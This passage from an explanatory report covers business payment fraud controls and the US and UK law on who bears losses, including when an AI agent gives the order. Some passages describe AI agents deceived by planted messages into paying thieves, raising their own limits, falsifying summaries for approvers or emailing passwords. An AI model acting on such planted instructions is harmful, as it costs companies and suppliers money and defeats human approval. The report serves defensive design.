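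The FBI urges victims to contact their bank immediately, but its totals don't show how recovery changes with each hour of delay, so we can't use them to calculate how much a 24-hour hold would save. They do show that banks froze hundreds of millions of dollars before the money was moved out of their reach.

Frozen money can take a long time to return. A union in Massachusetts lost $6.4 million in January 2023 after a spoofed email that seemed to come from its investment manager. Prosecutors didn't file their claim to the money until June 2024, and a court later granted them about $5.3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Forfeiture of Over $5M in Funds*. If a company's own hold stops a payment before it leaves, the clerk can cancel it.

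The Oregon city that lost over $6 million was Portland. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, in *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds* (2025), a scammer posing as an employee of a city contractor got into a payment system and changed the contractor's bank details. The city then paid the contractor's money into the wrong account. It notified law enforcement in March 2025, and the FBI's recovery team heard of the case in April.

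Portland recovered the money partly by luck. The elderly home buyer in Missouri had reported a fraudulent payment to the same account in March, and the FBI had already asked the receiving bank to freeze the account. The receiving bank therefore asked the sending bank whether the instructions for Portland's wire were valid. They were not, and the sending bank recalled the wire. On 16 April federal agents seized the $6,748,680 still in the account.

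The receiving bank's question served as a callback. Only that bank had a reason to distrust the account, because of an earlier complaint. If the thieves had used a new account, the bank would have had no complaint to act on.

### Staying under the limit

Scammers can often guess a company's limits because many companies choose round numbers. The fake invoices of August 2026 asked for just under $50,000. A thief can also split a large sum, as in the Arup fraud, where the employee made 15 transfers. A limit on the total paid to each payee catches some of this, but a thief with several accounts can avoid it, so the company also needs a limit on the total paid to all payees. It can also send a random sample of small payments for review, so that no amount is certain to escape attention.

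Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, so transaction limits don't stop it, but it is the most dangerous step in the fraud. Once the false account was in Portland's payment system, the city's next payment was the right amount for a real contractor. The hold therefore has to start when someone changes the details and cover every payment to that supplier until a person has confirmed the new account.

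Spending limits don't prevent harms that involve no payment, such as when the agent in the Varonis test emailed passwords to "Dan". A company could limit how many new people an agent may write to each day, or how many customer records it may send, but a single email containing the right password can still do all the damage.

### The cost to genuine payments

Most of the payments that a hold delays will be genuine. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) says that a substantial number of the transactions banks flag turn out to be legitimate, and that the 24-hour hold has caused some inconvenience. Mondo Visione (2025) published an official reply to customers who had complained about the hold. One customer wanted banks to exempt transfers to a customer's own account at another bank, but banks won't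 do this because they can't see who owns the receiving account.

In Britain, the Frontier Economics evaluation found that stronger controls had made some payments slower or more awkward, but it found limited evidence of wider harm to consumers or businesses. A late payment may still be expensive for a company, for example if a supplier won't release goods without it.

Exempting urgent payments from holds would help scammers, who nearly always say that their payment is urgent. It is better to let the hold run before the money is due. The company can register and phone a new supplier when it signs the contract, so that the first invoice doesn't trigger a hold weeks later. Singapore's banks similarly exempt standing instructions and bills from organisations they have already classified as billers, though customers can't approve their own exceptions in advance.

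### What a second approver adds

A second approver helps if he looks at something the first one didn't. Suppose the director approves the $48,000 payment and her deputy then sees a screen with the amount, the supplier's name and the note "approved by finance director". He still doesn't know whose account will receive the money. He may also check less carefully because she has already approved it, and she may have done the same because she knew he would look next.

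Scammers can use an honest colleague's approval as part of the deception. In the Fideuram case, they told the head of finance to expect the chairman's request.

The approvers also have to see the payment that the bank will make. Blackburn and colleagues warn that two people can approve a payment on screen while the ACH file sent to the bank contains something different. If an AI agent prepares both the on-screen summary and the file, it could be deceived into showing both approvers the supplier's old account and sending the bank the new one.

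A second approval would be more useful if the deputy checked the request independently. The deputy could open the signed contract and type in its account number without seeing the one in the request, and the software could then compare the two. A second AI agent would be a cheaper approver, but if it runs on the same model and reads the same email thread, the text that deceived the first agent may well deceive the second.

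There is less evidence for second approval than for holds. A comparison of companies with and without it would have to record what the second person looked at, because people following the same rule may check a request carefully or approve it automatically.

### Who may raise the limit?

A limit gives little protection if an attacker can easily raise it. Under the EU rules, customers can change their maximum at any time before placing a payment order, so a thief who has the customer's login may be able to raise the limit and then pay himself. An agent that uses the director's login might also raise the limit and pay the thief if it follows instructions in a planted message.

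Brazil requires a minimum wait before a higher Pix limit takes effect. The Singapore bank OCBC lets customers lock money through its app but not unlock it there, according to Magzter's *Why Singaporeans Are Okay With Locking Away Over 4B of Their Money*. Both designs make it slower or more awkward to loosen a protection than to tighten it.

A company could apply the same principle to its agents. Anyone in finance could immediately lower an agent's limit or stop the agent. Raising the limit would take a day and require approval from two people, neither of whom could give it by email or through the agent. Otherwise, a thief could start by sending a false instruction to raise the limit.

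### How checks combine

Suppose one check misses 20% of false requests and another misses 10%. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past both is:

0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, or 2%

Independence here means that a request which fools the first check is no more likely than any other to fool the second. If every request that fools the better check also fools the other, 10% get through, five times as many. The general formula is:

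share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

A fairly small overlap between the checks lets many more false requests through. Suppose that in 5% of false requests the thief controls an account that both checks rely on, so both fail. Even if the checks are independent for all other requests, about 5.8% of false requests get through, nearly three times the 2% the company expected.

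| Two checks | What could defeat both |
|---|---|
| Domain signature and a code sent by email | A thief in the mailbox |
| Approval in the agent's app and a call through an office app | One stolen password for both apps |
| The director's approval and her deputy's | A false summary that both of them read |
| A call to the supplier's old number and the bank's name check | A thief who has taken over the supplier's phone and opened an account in its name |

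The last pair is by far the strongest because the thief has to do two difficult, unrelated things. Replacing one of the first two checks with one that doesn't read the same mailbox would help more than adding a third that does.

A limit still reduces losses when all of these checks have failed. If a company receives 100 false requests for $48,000 each, it loses $96,000 if 2% get through and $480,000 if 10% do. If the bank rejects anything above $25,000 and the scammers respond by asking for exactly that amount, the losses fall to $50,000 and $250,000. The limit saves more in the second case, where the company had wrongly assumed that its two checks were independent.

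## Who bears the loss when an agent obeys a false instruction?

If a false instruction gets past every check and nobody can recover the money, the loss usually falls on the company, a bank or the supplier. In disputes between a company and its bank, courts mainly ask whether the payment order counts as the company's own. They have long decided this question in cases about dishonest directors, stolen passwords and deceived customers.

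### The US rule for business payments

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted, covers electronic payments by businesses, while a separate federal law covers consumer payments. Under Article 4A, the bank bears the loss from an unauthorised payment by default, but Section 4A-202 gives it two ways to shift that loss to the customer.

A payment order counts as the customer's if the bank shows that the customer authorised it or is bound by it under agency law (the rules on when one person's acts bind another). The bank can also rely on a security procedure that it agreed with the customer for checking orders. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Authorized and verified payment orders*, the order then counts as the customer's "whether or not authorized" if the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it followed the procedure and the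 customer's written instructions in good faith.

Under section 4A-203, the customer can still shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the thief wasn't someone the customer had trusted with payments and didn't get his access or information from a source the customer controlled. A company whose own computer leaked the password will struggle to prove this, even if it did nothing wrong.

| What happened | Who normally bears the loss |
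|---|---|
| The customer authorised the order | Customer |
| Unauthorised order, no agreed security procedure | Bank |
| Unauthorised order, unreasonable procedure | Bank |
| Unauthorised order, reasonable procedure, but the bank didn't follow it or act in good faith | Bank |
| Unauthorised order, reasonable procedure, followed in good faith | Customer, unless it proves that the leak came from elsewhere |

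A judge decides whether a security procedure is commercially reasonable by looking at the customer's wishes and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures similar banks and customers use. The procedure doesn't have to be the best available. If the customer refused a reasonable procedure and agreed in writing to be bound under one it preferred, the law treats the customer's choice as reasonable.

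States have recently tightened the definition of a security procedure. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Security procedure*, in force since January 2025, requiring an order to come from a known email address or phone number isn't a security procedure by itself. The New York State Senate's *Security Procedure* has the same wording, and the state's older text expired in June 2026. A bank therefore can't use the second route if it accepts an emailed payment order only because it came from the finance director's address. The measures a procedure may require include encryption and callbacks.

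### Three thefts with the right password

The First Circuit's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012) concerned a small builder in Maine that used online banking mainly for its Friday payroll. Its largest payroll payment had been $36,634.74. In May 2009, thieves with an employee's password and the answers to her security questions ordered six payments totalling $588,851. The bank blocked or recovered part of the money, but Patco lost the remaining $345,444.

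The bank's software gave the first fraudulent payment a risk score of 790 out of 1,000, when Patco's normal scores ran from 10 to 214, but nobody at the bank was reading the scores. Patco learned of the thefts six days after they began, from a mailed notice about a bounced payment.

The security questions should have been an extra barrier for suspicious payments. But in 2008 the bank lowered the amount that triggered them from $100,000 to $1, so Patco's staff had to type the answers for every payment. This gave software that records keystrokes many more chances to capture the answers. The appeals court found the system commercially unreasonable because the bank had increased this risk and then ignored its own warnings. The court sent the case back without ordering the bank to pay, and left open what responsibilities Patco had.

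Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for property buyers, lost $440,000 in March 2010 in a single wire to Cyprus. A thief had used a virus to steal an employee's password and imitate her computer. According to the Eighth Circuit's *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the bank had offered a daily limit and "dual control", under which a second employee approves each payment. Choice had refused both and signed a waiver for dual control.

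Four months before the theft, a Choice executive had forwarded a warning about this kind of scam and asked whether the bank could limit foreign wires. The bank couldn't, and recommended dual control again. The executive declined, because one employee was often alone in the office and it would be difficult "unless we all shared pass words". The court counted the checks Choice had refused in the bank's favour and left the loss with Choice. It also rejected the argument that a reasonable procedure must have a person review every order.

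A bank with a sound procedure can still be liable for the loss if it doesn't act in good faith. Thieves phished Experi-Metal, a Michigan metal shop, and used its valid login in January 2009. Comerica Bank processed almost 100 wires within a few hours, and $560,000 was never recovered, as Krebs on Security (2011) reported. The judge thought a bank dealing fairly with its customer would have stopped the wires sooner. As Alston & Bird explain, the bank had to prove it acted in good faith and failed to do so.

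Customers can't count on that argument. On 30 July 2026, a federal court in Michigan dismissed a suit against Fifth Third Bank over $2 million in fraudulent wires, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Eastern District of Michigan dismisses $2 million wire fraud suit* (2026).

### When the clerk really did send the payment

Patco, Choice and Experi-Metal lost money because a stranger used their logins. In ordinary business email compromise (BEC), the company's own clerk makes the payment, so the company has authorised it, and the bank can normally pass the loss on to the company without defending its security procedure.

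The company might try to recover the money from the bank that received it. Studco, a building-products company, sued a credit union after scammers posing as its steel supplier tricked it into sending about $559,000 to an account there. The name on the payments didn't match the name on the account. In *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), the Fourth Circuit overturned a judgment in Studco's favour because Article 4A lets the receiving institution rely on the account number unless it actually knows about the mismatch.

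A supplier whose payment went to a fraudster still wants to be paid. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), one car dealer sold another 20 Ford Explorers for about $736,000. A hacker in the seller's email account sent the buyer wire instructions, and the buyer paid the hacker and collected the cars. The trial judge ordered the buyer to pay again, but the Sixth Circuit sent the case back for a trial on how much each dealer's carelessness had contributed, so that the loss could be divided accordingly. The seller had let its email account be hacked, and the buyer had wired the money without phoning to confirm. The opinion isn't binding precedent, but it suggests that a company that doesn't phone to confirm may have to pay for the same goods twice, or at least share the loss.

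### A deceived customer's order in Britain

The result is much the same in English law for the company and its own bank. In 2018, criminals posing as investigators persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to move their savings to "safe accounts". She went to a Barclays branch twice and sent £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates. The bank phoned her before each transfer, and she confirmed both.

In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to refuse a payment its customer had been tricked into ordering. A bank must promptly carry out a customer's clear instruction, and the instruction is still the customer's even if a lie led her to give it. A bank and its customer can agree on a different rule in their contract, but Philipp and Barclays hadn't. The court thought Parliament and regulators should decide whether banks should refund customers who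 are tricked in this way.

The position changes when a dishonest agent gives the order. Suppose a company's director tells the bank to pay him the company's money. The company never authorised him to steal from it, so if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, it must check with the company before paying. If it doesn't check and the payment turns out to be unauthorised, it can't take the money from the company's account. *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026) stresses that the bank has no duty to investigate until something gives it reason to doubt the agent.

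### Britain's refund rules

The refund rules that took effect in October 2024 apply whether or not the payment was valid. They cover individuals, small charities and microenterprises (businesses with fewer than ten staff). The payment must go between UK accounts through one of two domestic payment systems. The victim's bank normally has five business days to refund the money, up to £85,000, and may deduct £100. The receiving bank owes half of the refund. Banks can refuse a customer who took too little care, unless the customer was vulnerable.

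Victims with eligible claims got back 88% of their losses, or £316 million, in the first 18 months, according to the payments regulator (PSR, 2026). Banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. But when scams outside the rules are included, the share of losses refunded rose from 54% to 65% and varied from 21% to 94% between firms, according to Frontier Economics.

A company large enough to have a finance director and an accounts clerk will often have more than nine employees, in which case these rules don't cover it. *Philipp* then applies, and the company bears the loss unless it can recover the money under its contract or through some other claim.

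### When an AI agent gives the order to the bank

None of these rulings involved an AI agent, so how they apply to one is open to argument. In the easiest case, the director's deceived agent emails the clerk, and the clerk, who has authority to make the payment, pays the $48,000. In both countries the company would very probably bear the loss, just as if a human assistant had passed on the false invoice.

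The result is less certain if the agent itself logs in to the bank and pays the thief. The company might say it had forbidden the agent to pay new accounts. In the US, the bank could reply that it had followed a reasonable security procedure, which makes the order effective even if nobody authorised it. The company would then find it very hard to shift the loss back to the bank under section 4A-203, because it had given the agent the login. If it had also given the agent the second approver's login, it would have defeated dual control in roughly the way the Choice executive feared.

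If the bank's procedure was unreasonable, the question is again whether the company authorised the payment, and agency law is hard to apply to AI agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that US courts often follow, limits agents to persons and explicitly excludes computer programs. A court could treat the software as the company's tool, or apply the rules for human agents by analogy.

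An English court would face a different difficulty, because a thieving director lacks authority on account of his dishonesty, but an agent that believes a planted message isn't cheating its principal. It is closer to Philipp, who sincerely wanted the payment made. This favours the bank, since the UK Supreme Court said that a bank need not inquire into a clear order from a defrauded customer, even when an agent with apparent authority gives it. The company could best reply that the agent had exceeded its limits and that the bank had reason to suspect this. It is unsettled whether a first payment to a new account, made by software at three in the morning, is reason enough.

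The same uncertainty affects a separate UK rule that banks must refund unauthorised payments by the end of the next business day. *Philipp* doesn't settle whether a payment counts as unauthorised when the customer's own software exceeded its instructions.

### What the agent's emails commit the company to

The director's agent can also bind her company to outsiders. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it. An electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and the official commentary treats the program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The Act largely leaves payment orders to Article 4A, so it matters more for purchases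 and promises than for the bank transfer.

Blaming the software is therefore a weak defence. After its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot's error didn't result from a criminal's deception.

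For human agents, courts distinguish actual from apparent authority. Actual authority covers what the principal agreed the agent could do. Apparent authority covers what an outsider may reasonably believe the agent can do, because of what the principal said or did. A principal can be liable through apparent authority for statements it would never have approved. In *Giwa v JNFX* (2025), the English Court of Appeal held a payments firm liable for its agent's lies to a currency broker, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal finds PSP liable for deceitful representations made by agent*.

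Suppose a director's agent has ordered goods from a supplier by email for six months, and she has instructed it in its prompt not to spend more than $5,000. A planted message then makes it order $48,000 of equipment. The agent had no actual authority to place that order, but the supplier can't see the prompt and the company has paid for months of earlier orders, so the supplier has a decent argument that the company must pay. That argument fails if the company had told the supplier about the limit, or if each order included a mandate stating the limit.

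Apparent authority could also change the result in a case like Beau Townsend's, where a hacker sent the false bank details. If the seller's own AI agent had sent them after reading a planted message, the buyer could argue that the payment instructions came from a system the seller had chosen. This seems a stronger position than the real buyer had, though the buyer would still have to explain why it didn't phone to check.

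The agent's provider is unlikely to cover much of the loss. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. For someone who had paid $20 a month for a year, the cap would be $240, even if the agent had paid a $48,000 invoice. Business contracts have their own terms, and a company can try to negotiate a higher cap before it gives an agent access to its payments.

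### Who has a reason to pay for the checks?

A party that bears a share *s* of a loss *L* gains from a check only if:

cost of the check < *s* × *L*

Suppose a receiving bank could prevent £30,000 of fraud by spending £10,000 on spotting criminals' accounts. If the bank bears none of the loss, it saves nothing by doing so. Under the UK's equal split of losses, it saves £15,000, so the spending is worthwhile. If spotting the accounts cost £20,000, it would still be worthwhile overall, but not for the bank.

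Frontier Economics' evaluation gives the best evidence that banks respond when they have to refund fraud losses. Receiving banks rarely paid refunds before October 2024, and many added monitoring of incoming payments as the new rules approached. One firm that hadn't joined the earlier voluntary refund code called the rules "the main driver behind the investment" and added, among other things, a way to hold and release risky payments. Losses also fell most at the firms that previously had the highest fraud rates. Because the rules took effect for every firm at once, the evaluation had no comparison group of firms without a duty to refund.

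Frontier Economics subtracted £44 million to £56 million in extra costs to firms from the £73 million yearly fall in losses, leaving a gain of £17 million to £29 million. The result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million if the rules also caused the whole rise in international scams and if scams that victims have yet to report fell as much as reported ones.

| Rule | Who has a reason to act | Checks it encourages |
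|---|---|---|
| Article 4A, stolen login | The bank, then the customer if it refuses what the bank offers | Dual control, limits, alerts on unusual payments |
| Article 4A and *Philipp*, payment by the real clerk | The paying company | Callbacks, holds on changed accounts |
| *Beau Townsend* | Both buyer and supplier | Callbacks by the buyer, better mailbox security and signed invoices from the supplier |
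| UK refund rules | Both banks, for small payers | Holds, warnings, closer watch on receiving accounts |
| Apparent authority | The company that uses the agent | Mandates and limits that outsiders can see |

The US rules give banks little reason to stop ordinary BEC. A bank protects itself by offering dual control and getting any refusal in writing, even if the customer's office is too small to realistically use dual control. After *Studco*, a receiving bank that compares names with account numbers may even face more legal risk than one that doesn't, because it could learn of a mismatch and become liable.

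The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act gives some support to signing messages. If two companies agree on a procedure for detecting altered or mistaken messages and only one follows it, that company can avoid the effect of an alteration or mistake that the other would have caught by following the procedure. A supplier and a customer who agree to sign their invoices and orders would therefore both have a legal reason to keep checking the signatures.

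A company can also use Article 4A to make its bank enforce an agent's limits. The bank has to prove that it followed any written instruction restricting which orders it may accept, unless the instruction conflicts with their agreement or arrives too late to act on. Before connecting an agent, the company could therefore tell the bank in writing to refuse any payment from the agent's login that is above $5,000 or goes to an account not on an approved list. If the bank accepted the instruction and then paid the thief $48,000 anyway, it couldn't rely on its security procedure to make the company bear the loss. The company wouldn't get this protection by setting the limit only in the agent's prompt.
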